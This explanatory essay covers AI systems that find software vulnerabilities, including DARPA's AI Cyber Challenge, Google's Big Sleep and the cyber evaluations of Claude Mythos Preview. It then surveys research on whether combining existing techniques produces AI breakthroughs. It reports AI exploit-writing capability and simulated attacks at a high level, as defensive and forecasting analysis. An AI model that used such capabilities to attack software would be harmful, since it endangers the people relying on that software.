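A language model that writes proofs can guess freely, because a proof checker rejects its mistakes. Security researchers can check their guesses in a similar way, by running a program on an input they suspect it mishandles and seeing whether it fails. A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, for example to shut a program down or take control of a computer. An exploit is a working method of using the flaw, and a patch is a code change that removes it. Since 2024, systems that combine language models with older testing tools have found vulnerabilities in widely used software. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at this work.

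### Three ways to look for a flaw

Fuzzing, which dates from around 1990, means feeding a program huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches a new part of the code and make further random changes to it. Developers usually add a sanitizer, a tool that stops the program as soon as it misuses memory. Fuzzing raises few false alarms, because every report comes with an input that anyone can run again.

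Fuzzing's weakness is that random changes seldom produce an input with the right structure. Suppose a program continues reading a file only if it begins with a particular four-byte sequence. A random file passes that check with probability 1 in 256⁴, about 1 in 4.3 billion. Fuzzers can get around a check this simple, but compressed data or a complicated text pattern can still stop them.

Static analysis inspects code without running it and looks for patterns that often cause problems. The first static analysis tools appeared in the 1970s. They cover code that no test reaches, but they raise many false alarms because they often cannot determine whether a flagged problem could actually occur.

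A language model can read the code, work out which inputs the program expects and write one. In the example above, it can read the four bytes directly from the code. It can also recognize when new code repeats an old mistake. But it sometimes reports flaws that do not exist, so it needs a way to check its reports, such as running the program. A fuzzer can then try millions of variations on an input that the model got nearly right.

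### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a contest for automatic hacking systems from 2014 to 2016. The systems worked on simplified programs and relied on fuzzing and on symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and solves for values that lead to a chosen point in the program. The AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, added language models and moved to real open-source software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system.

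The main study of the contest is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026). Seven of the 42 teams reached the final. Each finalist received $85,000 of computing and $50,000 of language-model credits, and its system ran for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in copies of real projects, most of them written for the contest so that they would not be in the models' training data. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw and up to six for a patch, with further points for matching the two correctly.

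| | Semifinal, August 2024 | Final, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found | 1 | 18 |

These figures come from DARPA (2024) and DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 real flaws in the final, 12 of them patched. The improvement over the semifinal is hard to interpret because the software, budgets and language models had all changed.

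DARPA puts the cost at about $152 per successful task. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the teams spent $359,000 in all, $82,000 of it on language models. At $152 each, that would be about 2,400 successes, so the same flaw must count many times. Dividing the total by the 54 planted flaws gives about $6,600 per flaw. That figure includes seven teams duplicating one another's work, and it is still well within the range that companies pay outsiders for reporting a flaw.

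The systems remained useful afterwards. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists had found 83 more vulnerabilities in real software by March 2026.

### What the language models added

Zhang and colleagues tested ordinary fuzzing on the 63 planted flaws under laboratory conditions, and it found 34. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, whose inputs tend to need more structure. The teams' systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing could not.

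Zhang and colleagues credit most of these 22 to language models. Three teams had added little besides a language model to basic fuzzing, and all three found flaws that fuzzing missed. In 15 of the 22 cases, the system also had information about which code had recently changed, which narrowed the search. This is good evidence that the combination helped, but it is not a true ablation, because nobody reran a finished system without its language model.

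More elaborate combinations did not reliably do better. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than the runner-up, using several methods of finding bugs and eight patching agents side by side. But Shellphish, whose system had 53 components, came fifth, behind a small team whose code was more than 90% AI-written. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues, 2025) reports that the small team's system found 28 vulnerabilities. Reliability explains most of the difference in scores. Several systems broke down partway through, two of them probably because one large project filled their disks. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that ran only ordinary fuzzing and a simple patching agent, without breaking down, would have reached the top three.

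Automatic checks helped less with patching, because the absence of a crash is much weaker evidence of a fix than a crash is of a flaw. Claude Code produced correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues gave it an input that triggered each one. But human reviewers rejected 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Some of these only hid the crash, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring teams reduced the share of wrong patches to between 16% and 21%.

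### Big Sleep

Google was building a similar system at the same time. Its security team, Project Zero, introduced an agent framework called Naptime in June 2024 and developed it into Big Sleep with DeepMind. Google Project Zero (2024) reports that in early October Big Sleep found an exploitable memory flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it the same day. According to SecurityWeek, Google's researchers could not find the flaw again with traditional fuzzing.

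Big Sleep ran on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from earlier that year. Willison, in *From Naptime to Big Sleep*, says it worked partly because language models are well suited to finding variants of flaws that developers have already patched, and fuzzing often misses these variants. By the summer of 2025, Big Sleep had found several more vulnerabilities, including an SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about, although Google's *A summer of security* says the company's threat researchers had supplied a lead.

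The systems in DARPA's semifinal found a real SQLite bug two months before Big Sleep did. Several groups succeeded within months of one another, and within a year of the release of the models they used, so this looks like another multiple discovery with a short lag.

### A stronger model in a simple scaffold

The scaffold for Mythos Preview, described in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), was much simpler than those of the DARPA finalists. The researchers put a project's code on an isolated computer, started Claude Code and asked it in one paragraph to look for a vulnerability. The model read the code, identified possible vulnerabilities and tested them by running the program. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy filtered out unimportant reports.

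Anthropic had used the same scaffold with earlier models. The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which preceded it by about two months. The last row is from *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for patched Firefox flaws | 2 | 181 |
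| Less serious crashes, about 7,000 starting points | 250–275 | 595 |
| Complete takeovers of a program, same test | 0 | 10 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step simulated attack | 16 | 22 |

The evidence therefore suggests that the 2026 jump came from the model rather than the combination. Carlini and colleagues say they did not train Mythos Preview for these abilities, and that they came from general improvements in programming, reasoning and working independently. AISI used a simple scaffold, and in the simulated attack it gave both models the same limit of 100 million tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon reached a similar level. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI, too, regards such skills as a by-product of general progress.

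The older tools are still in use, however. The 7,000 starting points came from OSS-Fuzz, a service that fuzzes open-source projects, and a sanitizer still separates real memory errors from false ones. When Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, all were real. A version of Mythos Preview that could read code but not run it would probably do worse. The elaborate machinery around the model did become unnecessary, much as newer programming agents stopped needing special commands.

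The scaffold was simple, but running it about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost Anthropic just under $20,000. The runs produced several dozen findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would find it.

The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes Anthropic's account. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding vulnerabilities and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, checked Anthropic's public list of findings after five months and could not make the entries add up to the 421 fixes claimed.

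Schneier's doubt is more convincing about finding flaws, where Anthropic's own crash test shows only about a twofold gain, than about exploiting them, where the gap between the models is very large. Most of the flaws found also seem to be real. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 apparently serious flaws in open-source software. About 91% were real, though only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated.

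### What people expected

DARPA anticipated that this capability would come from combining language models with existing security tools. When it launched its challenge in 2023, it bet millions of dollars that such systems could find and repair flaws without human help, though none had yet publicly found an important one. But the contest rewarded large, purpose-built systems, and three years later a general-purpose model needed little more than a short request and a computer to run the code on to find flaws.

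The capability arrived sooner than people expected. After Big Sleep's first discovery, ITPro told readers in the headline of *Google’s Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* not to expect game-changing tools "any time soon". Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a year and a half later.

Even careful measurement underestimated the pace of progress. AISI measures time horizons as METR does, but for security tasks and at an 80% success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that it estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and had revised this to 4.7 months by February 2026, and that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The revision raised the implied growth over a year from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold.

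AISI does not present its curve as a forecast, and its longest tasks are too short to measure the newest models properly. But anyone who planned safeguards around the November estimate would have expected models like these considerably later. Anthropic's public assessment also went out of date quickly. In March 2026 the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them, and a month later it described a model that was very good at both.

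### Whether defenders or attackers gained more

Defenders and attackers can use the same system, since both start by finding flaws. Anthropic gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing, which offered Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that maintain important software. In the first month or so, these organisations found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

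The best evidence on the outcome is Mosk (2026), *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, which compares large US technology companies that had access with Chinese and Russian ones that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their vulnerability disclosures and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two-thirds.

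That last share fell because the number of disclosed flaws grew, while Mosk finds that the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. For example, a company might once have disclosed 100 flaws, of which attackers exploited three, and now disclose 300, of which they still exploit three. The share falls from 3% to 1%, but the company suffers as many attacks as before. Finding many more flaws without giving attackers an opening is a real gain for defenders, but successful attacks did not become rarer.

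Developers have not fixed flaws as fast as Anthropic has reported them. By late May 2026 the company had reported 530 serious flaws to open-source developers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, but some developers asked Anthropic to slow its reporting because they could not keep up. Delays are dangerous because turning a published flaw into an exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks, and models can now do it much faster.

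Rushing to patch software also carries risks. By mid-November, the number of vulnerabilities disclosed that year had passed 100,000, more than double the total for 2025. Hendrix and Faler (2026), in *Bugmageddon?*, link a series of outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and other organisations to hurried patching.

On this evidence, defenders with early access gained more than attackers did in 2026. The restricted release may have contributed as much to this advantage as the technology did. Mosk warns that restricted releases leave software less secure in some countries than in others. This comparison also can't be used to predict what happens once attackers have equally capable models.

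## How often combinations produce breakthroughs

The systems that find software flaws are the last of seven cases in which combining existing methods brought a large gain. The table compares one system from each case with its parts, or with the best alternative that lacked the combination.

| System | Main components | Lag | Without and with the combination | What else changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
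| AlphaGo, 2015 | Tree search (2006), deep image networks (2012) | 3 years | Elo 1517 for a network alone, 1457 for search alone, 2416 together | New way to train the value network, more hardware, a large team |
| RAG, May 2020 | BART (2019), DPR (April 2020) | 1 month | 34.5% for a larger model without search, 44.5% for RAG | Little |
| Murdock's Big Sleep, January 2021 | BigGAN (2018), CLIP (January 2021) | 13 days | No ablation, but neither part could draw from a description alone | Little |
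| SWE-agent, May 2024 | ReAct (2022), GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 6 months | 2.7% of bugs fixed without it, 18.0% with it | More computation per bug |
| o1, September 2024 | Policy-gradient learning (1992), step-by-step writing (2020), STaR (2022) | 2.5 years | 15.6% on AIME before training, 77.9% after (R1-Zero) | Better base models, longer solutions |
| AlphaGeometry, January 2024 | Deductive database (2000), language models | Unclear, as some parts were new | 14 of 30 problems for the solver alone, 25 with the model | New training data, a new half of the solver |
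| AI Cyber Challenge systems, 2024–25 | Fuzzing (about 1990), language models (2024) | Under a year | 34 of 63 flaws for fuzzing alone, 22 others found by the teams | Information about recent code changes |

The lags depend on which components count as necessary. If o1 also needed a good enough base model, its lag may have been much shorter.

How many of the seven count as combinations depends partly on the last column. RAG, Murdock's Big Sleep and SWE-agent are close to pure combinations. A strict judge might leave out AlphaGeometry, which owed much to its new training data.

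All seven are in the table because they worked, so we can't use them to estimate the combination share (the fraction of jumps that come from combining techniques) or the success rate (the fraction of attempts that produce a jump). Estimating either one requires lists compiled for other reasons.

### What share of advances are combinations

The largest such list is the US patent record. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied the patents granted between 1790 and 2010. Examiners label each patent with one or more of about 161,000 codes, each for a narrow technology, such as the use of superconductors above 30 kelvin for measuring or testing. The codes describe only the technologies relevant to what is new in the invention.

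Seventy-seven percent of the patents have at least two codes. In the nineteenth century nearly half had only one, but that share has since fallen to about 12%.

Youn and colleagues also counted how often a patent has a set of codes that no earlier patent had. About 60% of new patents do, and this share has stayed roughly constant for almost two centuries. The other 40% refine an existing combination. The number of new codes grew as fast as the number of patents until about 1870, and then its growth slowed sharply. Since then, inventors have mostly recombined existing technologies.

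They have also tried very few of the possible combinations. With 161,000 codes, there are about 13 billion pairs and 700 trillion sets of three. Many would be useless, such as the espresso-making toothbrush that Youn and colleagues give as an example.

These figures cover patents in general, most of which are not breakthroughs. If combining technologies made breakthroughs more likely, more than 88% of recent breakthroughs would be combinations, but the patent study does not report breakthroughs separately. A patent can also have two technology codes without the combination being what produced the gain. The count depends on how finely the patent office divides technologies, since splitting one code into two can make a single technology count as a combination.

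The closest thing to a neutral list of AI breakthroughs comes from the Median Group, a research organisation that wanted to forecast when AI would reach human-level ability. According to Epoch AI's review of such forecasts, the group collected discoveries at least as significant as the LSTM, fitted a straight line to their number since 1945, and extended it to a guessed total that human-level AI would need. Epoch AI's staff gave this model a weight of only 3% among the five they compared. Their doubts concern the forecast, so the list could still be useful.

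The Median Group's model does not separate the entries on its list into combinations and new components, so someone would have to sort them to estimate what share are combinations. Even a sorted list would probably understate that share, because the Median Group was looking for fundamental insights, and a system like SWE-agent can produce a large improvement without containing one.

### Replacement and new data

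Li, Lin and Wu (2024) doubt that breakthroughs come from combining at all. In *Can Generative AI Generate Breakthrough Ideas?*, they argue that a breakthrough replaces an older idea that did the same job. Nobody would combine a candle with a light bulb, because the bulb is a better source of light. Two things with different jobs can be combined, but the result has to compete with both. A microwave oven with a built-in television would be new and perhaps useful, but it would not replace ordinary microwaves or televisions.

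They tested this on 34.8 million journal articles from 1900 to 2010, using the disruption index. The index is high when later papers cite an article but not its sources, which suggests that the article made those sources obsolete, and low when later papers cite both. Li and colleagues also asked twenty scientists to name papers that had disrupted their fields. Those papers had an average index in the top 2%, so the index seems to match experts' judgement of which papers are disruptive.

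The study had two main results:

- Among disruptive articles, 48% were in the same field as their most influential source, about 24 times the share expected by chance.
- Articles that drew on more distant fields were less disruptive, in every discipline, period and size of team. The same pattern appeared in 3,382 papers that existed in an early and a later version. When researchers widened the range of ideas between versions, the paper tended to become less disruptive.

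The first result does not conflict with the seven cases, because an invention can replace its rivals by combining parts. AlphaGo made earlier Go programs obsolete by combining tree search with neural networks. Youn and colleagues list the light bulb as a combination of electricity, a heated filament, an inert gas and a glass bulb.

The second result concerns fields as far apart as discrete mathematics and organic chemistry. Most of the seven AI cases combined methods from neighbouring parts of computer science, so the result is mainly a warning about combining more distant fields.

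The index may also undercount breakthroughs that combine existing techniques. A later paper that cites RAG will often cite DPR and BART too, which RAG combines. The index would then class RAG as a refinement, however large its gain. Li and colleagues are probably right that mixing distant ideas is a poor way to produce a breakthrough, but their evidence does not show that breakthroughs are rarely made of older parts.

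Freethink's *There are no new ideas in AI*, an essay from 2025, accepts that the ideas are old but attributes the progress to new data. It lists four breakthroughs, each of which let developers learn from a new source on a large scale:

| Breakthrough | New source of data |
|---|---|
| Deep neural networks (2012) | ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures |
| Transformers and language models (2017) | Text from the web |
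| Training on human feedback (2022) | People's ratings of answers |
| Reasoning models (2024) | Programs that check answers |

As evidence, the essay describes researchers who spent about a year developing a language model with a different design from the transformer. On the same data, it performed about as well as BERT. The essay concludes that any design can learn only so much from a given set of data, and that the next breakthrough will come from a data source such as video.

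AlphaGeometry, which was trained on generated examples, fits the view that breakthroughs come from new sources of data well. Reasoning models fit it only partly. Mathematics problems with known answers had existed for years, but making good use of them required combining step-by-step writing with reinforcement learning. When a combination of techniques gives access to a new source of data, the two explanations describe the same event.

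Other cases fit the essay's argument badly, since Murdock's Big Sleep involved no training and Facebook's Go program learned from about as many human games as AlphaGo did. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the advantage of transformers over LSTMs grows with scale, so the essay is probably wrong to suggest that developers without transformers might have done as well with LSTMs.

Nobody seems to have measured what share of AI breakthroughs come from combining existing techniques. The share is probably high if "combination" is defined loosely, but the patents suggest that it would be high for unremarkable work too.

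### How often a technique works

The success rate is harder to estimate, and the best-known survey of gains covers only successes. Davidson and colleagues estimated compute-equivalent gains for more than a dozen techniques that improve a language model after its main training. Most had a gain above 5 on at least one benchmark, meaning that matching the improvement would take more than five times the training compute, and many were above 20. Applying a technique usually required a one-time use of less than 1% of the original training compute, although some techniques made each answer take about 100 times more compute to produce.

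The gains look less consistent when the best and worst results for each technique stand side by side:

| Technique | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | More than 20 (facts, arithmetic, dates) | None (translation) |
| Adding RETRO's retrieval to a trained model | 43 (Wikipedia text) | Almost none (two of four tests) |
| Worked examples in the prompt | More than 26 (a set of language tasks) | About 2 (two other tests) |
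| Step-by-step writing | More than 67 (a letter puzzle) | Under 9 (several mathematics tests) |
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | More than 3,900 (following instructions) | None (many language tests) |

InstructGPT's figure is so large partly because the test measured exactly what the training was meant to improve. Not every technique in the survey is a combination, but those that add tools or retrieval to a model are.

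The survey includes only techniques that worked well enough to be published. Their developers also had to compare them with a larger model, because Davidson and colleagues needed that comparison to calculate the gain. Davidson and colleagues point out that developers are more likely to include it when it makes their method look good. Developers also choose which benchmarks to report. The survey therefore shows how much a successful technique can add, but the share of its entries with a gain above 5 is almost no help in estimating the chance that a new idea will work.

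One entry does offer a glimpse of the failures. DeepMind's AlphaCode, a 2022 system for solving programming-contest problems, used six improvements, and its developers published the score after adding each one. With 1,000 candidate programs per problem, a model with a billion parameters solved 6.7% of the problems at the start. The scores then went as follows:

| Change, in order | Problems solved | Difference |
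|---|---|---|
| An extra training task, filling in hidden words | 6.6% | −0.1 |
| Tempering, an adjustment to the training | 7.7% | +1.1 |
| Labels for each problem's topic and difficulty | 6.8% | −0.9 |
| Labels for correct and incorrect programs | 10.6% | +3.8 |
| A method that concentrates on the likeliest solutions | 12.4% | +1.8 |
| Grouping programs that behave alike | 12.2% | −0.2 |

Three of the six ideas raised the score and three lowered it, although the smallest differences may be due to chance. The result could change with a different order or more candidates. AlphaCode's developers had decided to keep these six, so the success rate among everything they tried was presumably lower than half. Together the six raised the score by about 6, and most of the improvement came from two of them.

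The largest gains in the survey came from combining several techniques. WebGPT, with a second model to choose among its answers, had a gain of more than 220 on a test of truthfulness. Minerva, a Google model trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers, gave the most common of its many answers and had a gain of about 2,400 on hard mathematics. Davidson and colleagues put little confidence in either figure. They expected each extra technique to add less than the one before, but had too little data to test this.

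### Why separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues later tested this for techniques used in the main training of language models. Besides the shortfall in the total gain since the LSTM (7.9 instead of 21.7), they found another among newer improvements alone. They reversed four changes in a modern transformer that developers had adopted since 2017, including one to how it tracks word order. The separate gains multiply to 3.55, but the four changes together saved a factor of only 1.33.

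They explain the shortfall by comparing a language model to a car. A modern car with a Ford Model T engine might run worse than a Model T, because its other parts do not suit the engine. Someone who tested each part by swapping in the Model T's version would overestimate every part's contribution.

A few changes also accounted for most of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at the amount of compute in use in 2023, all the improvements they considered saved a factor of about 3,360:

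- Moving from LSTMs to early transformers saved a factor of 352.
- Following the "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training text, instead of an earlier rule, saved a factor of 3.7.
- Everything else together saved a factor of about 2.6.

Because these factors multiply, the natural way to divide the credit is by their logarithms. The first two account for

log(352 × 3.7) / log(3,360) ≈ 0.88,

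or 88% of the total.

Both of these changes save more as models grow. In the experiments, the part of a model's error that training can remove fell in proportion to C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM, where C is the training compute. It follows that the transformer's advantage grows in proportion to

C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) ≈ C^0.39,

so ten times more compute makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. Reversing the four newer changes hardly altered the exponent, which means that they save roughly the same factor at any size.

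The 88% is extrapolated from very small models, with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two large changes still made up most of the gain in every case, so the conclusion that progress was concentrated in them is more reliable than the exact percentage.

Neither the transformer nor the Chinchilla rule is a typical combination. The transformer was a new network design, although it reused an existing mechanism called attention, and the Chinchilla rule is a better way to allocate training compute. Adding small published improvements to a transformer is much closer to what *Rainbow* did for Atari games, but developers gained far less from doing so than from these two advances. Weighted by the size of each advance, the combination share in this part of AI could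 therefore be quite low. But the study deliberately leaves out reasoning, tools and scaffolds, which are the source of several of the seven cases.

The results also make the success rate harder to estimate. A technique that saves more computation in larger models can look mediocre when tested on a small one, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some techniques would even make a small model worse. A student with one graphics processor and a company with thousands could therefore test the same combination and correctly report opposite results.

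### Jumps across the history of technology

Another approach is to ask how often any technology jumps, whatever the cause. AI Impacts studied 38 trends and found at least one large and robust discontinuity in 12 of them (32%). A discontinuity was large if it represented at least 100 years of progress at once, and robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the break to be clear. The two AI trends, for AlexNet and for chess programs, were not among the 12.

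The 32% is an upper bound because AI Impacts deliberately looked for jumps. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains that the researchers gathered about ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a reward, and searching for pictures of graphs with sudden rises. They also favoured measures with easily found data. About fifty suggestions had not yet been fully investigated.

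Other figures from the same study make jumps look much rarer. The average trend had about one large, robust discontinuity per thousand years, and only 1.4% of new data points produced one. Large discontinuities occurred in 11 of the 16 trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of the largest ship, but in none of the six that tracked something close to a product's actual purpose, such as the amount of cotton one person could process in a day.

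Six trends are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the difference is plausible because improving one feature a great deal is usually easier than improving everything that makes a product useful. Many AI benchmarks resemble single features. For example, SWE-bench Verified rewards passing tests, which is narrower than writing fixes that maintainers would accept.

The method also excludes some of the events most relevant to combinations. AI Impacts requires at least two earlier data points, so the first results on a new benchmark cannot count as a jump. It also excludes measures that rise from zero, because the first of anything, such as a new brand of scooter, would then count as an infinite jump. But a combination often makes something possible for the first time, as when CLIP and BigGAN together let people generate images from a description using public models.

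AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) argues that if a new ability matters, some broader measure that people already cared about should jump as well, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. This argument works well for economic effects, but less well for a narrow, dangerous ability, which could do harm long before it affected any broad measure.

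A list of technologies chosen without regard to discontinuities would give a fairer rate. One forecaster took 50 technologies from Wikipedia's history of technology, read briefly about each, and judged that 19 had seen a discontinuity. Twelve of these, or 24% of the list, were big. The forecaster also estimated that a technology that has a discontinuity at some point has about a 1% chance of one in any given year, several times the rate in the AI Impacts study. Much of that difference arises because the forecaster counted years from 1750 at the earliest, while some of the AI Impacts trends go back thousands of years. For AI, the forecaster guessed that there was a 30% chance of a large and robust discontinuity, but admitted that this adjustment followed no principled method.

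A member of the AI Impacts team replied that the two studies measure different stages of the same filter. The 24% is the share of technologies that look promising after a quick check. The 32% is the share of promising candidates that still qualify after someone has collected the data. Seven of the forecaster's likely big jumps were in areas that AI Impacts had studied, and three of the seven had held up. Applying that fraction to the first figure gives

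0.24 × 3/7 ≈ 0.10,

or about one technology in ten. The forecaster had reached a similar 8% by assuming that a third of the big jumps would survive closer study.

According to the reply, broad fields such as robotics have more chances to produce a jump because they contain many technologies. One in ten may therefore be too high for a single method and too low for AI as a whole. Seven overlapping cases are also a small sample, and the original judgements were quick and subjective.

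None of these figures is a success rate for combinations, because neither count includes what caused each jump or how many attempts it took. But if large jumps of every kind are this rare, and researchers routinely combine older methods, the great majority of combinations must fail to produce one.

### Many attempts at low odds

A low success rate can still produce regular breakthroughs if enough people try. Suppose one attempt in 100 succeeds and researchers make 200 attempts. The chance that a single attempt fails is 0.99. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, and the chance of at least one success is

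1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

The success rate of one in 100 is purely an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the rate were one in 1,000, the same 200 attempts would have only an 18% chance of producing at least one success.

Real attempts are not independent. Research groups read the same papers and use the same few base models, so if one group fails because the model is too weak, the others will probably fail too. The next table keeps the average success rate at 1% but changes how the 200 attempts are related:

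| How the attempts are related | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All independent | 87% |
| A 50% chance that the components are ready, in which case each attempt has a 2% chance | 49% |
| Twenty groups of ten, where each group succeeds or fails as a whole | 18% |
| A 10% chance that the components are ready, in which case each attempt has a 10% chance | 10% |
| All succeed or fail together | 1% |

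In the second row, for example, the calculation is 0.5 × (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) ≈ 0.49. The expected number of successes is two in every row, so correlation makes successes cluster together without changing their average number. In the fourth row there are usually no successes, but if the components are ready, about 20 attempts succeed.

The successes in Go, bug-fixing agents and security came in clusters, so the seven cases look more like the correlated rows than the first row. Copying can also produce clusters, because one published success encourages others. But several of the successes in Go and security were at least partly independent, which suggests that a shared component had become good enough.

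Correlation also changes what a run of failures means. Take the second row again, and suppose that all 200 attempts fail. The chance that the components are ready drops from 50% to

(0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰) / (0.5 × 0.98²⁰⁰ + 0.5) ≈ 1.7%.

The failures strongly suggest that something was missing at the time, but they are only weak evidence that the idea was bad. AutoGPT's loop rarely finished a task in 2023, and similar loops worked well once the models inside them improved. Earlier failures lose most of their relevance when a better component appears, so an estimate of how often combinations succeed will be too low if it still includes them.

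## Whether the combinations could have been foreseen

Someone who watched AutoGPT fail in 2023 could have predicted that similar agents would work once the models improved, without knowing which design would succeed, in what year or how well. Foreseeing a combination can mean predicting any of four things:

- that some combination of existing techniques will bring a jump
- which techniques it will join
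- when it will work
- how large the gain will be

Predicting that some combination will work is easy, because so many people are trying, but it doesn't tell anyone what to prepare for. Predicting which one is much harder, partly because there are so many candidates. A list of 50 techniques contains

50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs and 50 × 49 × 48 / 6 = 19,600 triples.

One person spending an hour on each combination would need about seven months of full-time work for the pairs and about ten years for the triples. *Rainbow* added six techniques to DQN, and 50 techniques give almost 16 million sets of six. An expert could quickly dismiss most of these, but the same parts can fit together in several ways. OpenAI used CLIP to choose among finished pictures, while Murdock used it to improve a single picture step by step.

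In the seven cases, people often predicted one or two of three things correctly: the techniques, the date and the size of the gain. No known forecast named all three. The Go forecasts that came closest on the date did not name the method. Kokotajlo described language-model agents and got the years nearly right, but gave no scores. DARPA chose the right combination for finding software flaws and set a deadline, but did not anticipate in any published plan how little else a strong model would need.

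### Multiple discovery

If several groups independently build the same thing, it was probably within reach of anyone who knew the field. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of nearly 150 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. They argued that an invention becomes almost inevitable once its parts exist and people want it. The sociologist Robert Merton later collected 264 such cases. According to *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014), Merton came to think that discoveries made by only one person are the exception and need a special explanation.

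Merton's mathematical model assumes that many people could make a given discovery, each with a small and independent chance. If μ people make it on average, the chance that exactly k people do is

e^(−μ)·μ^k / k!.

With μ = 1, there is a 37% chance that nobody makes the discovery, a 37% chance that one person does, an 18% chance that two do, and an 8% chance that three or more do. Five or more people should make it only about 0.4% of the time.

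Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, tested this model with the disruption index they had used to study breakthroughs. They took 12,564 highly cited papers that each made an earlier paper largely obsolete, and grouped those that displaced the same one. For example, papers by Alonzo Church in 1936 and Alan Turing in 1937 both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results on the limits of mathematical proof. Large groups were much more common than the model predicts. The same was true of Merton's own cases, another researcher's list of 1,434 cases, and discoveries of similar protein structures.

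The excess of large groups suggests that discoverers do not act independently, much as researchers who share base models tend to succeed or fail together. Li and colleagues also conclude that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right conditions. Their evidence is weaker here, because lists like Merton's leave out discoveries that only one person made and those nobody has made yet. Two papers that displace the same predecessor may also contain quite different ideas.

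The rate of simultaneous discovery also depends on how it is defined. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes 64 of 80 papers as simultaneous discoveries, but in 30 of these the same researchers spread one finding over several publications. The other 34, or 43% of the 80, are independent discoveries.

Among the AI cases, Go and CLIP provide the best evidence that the combinations could have been foreseen. Two groups published deep networks for Go in the same month, and several people were steering image generators with CLIP within a day of its release. The evidence from reasoning models is weaker because DeepSeek and Moonshot already knew that OpenAI had succeeded, and knowing that something works makes it much easier to predict.

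Even the good examples of foresight show only that experts could see a combination coming once its parts were nearly ready, usually months ahead rather than years. Many groups can also converge on an approach that doesn't work. Before 2024, people trying to improve language models' reasoning worked on tree search and on scoring each reasoning step, but DeepSeek could not get either to work. A survey of what experts were trying in 2023 would have favored those methods at least as much as the one that worked.

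### Predicting which ideas people will combine

A computer can search the literature for ideas that people are likely to combine soon. In 2021 a contest called Science4Cast asked entrants to do this for AI. Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, describe the method, known as link prediction:

1. Extract the concepts from the titles and abstracts of published papers. About 143,000 AI papers yielded 64,719 concepts.
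2. Link two concepts if they appear together in any title or abstract.
3. Take pairs that had no link at some past date, and rank them by how likely they are to gain one within a few years.
4. Compare the ranking with what researchers went on to publish.

Simple measures work surprisingly well. Valente (2022), in *Link Prediction of Artificial Intelligence Concepts using Low Computational Power*, entered the contest using two laptops and relied mainly on counts of neighbours, the other concepts to which each concept has a link. One of these measures, the Adamic–Adar index, adds up

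1 / log d

over all the neighbours that two concepts share, where d is the number of links each neighbour has. With natural logarithms, a shared neighbour with 10 links adds 0.43, while one with 100,000 links adds only 0.09. Two techniques that both appear alongside a specialised problem are therefore more likely to meet than two that merely both appear alongside "neural network".

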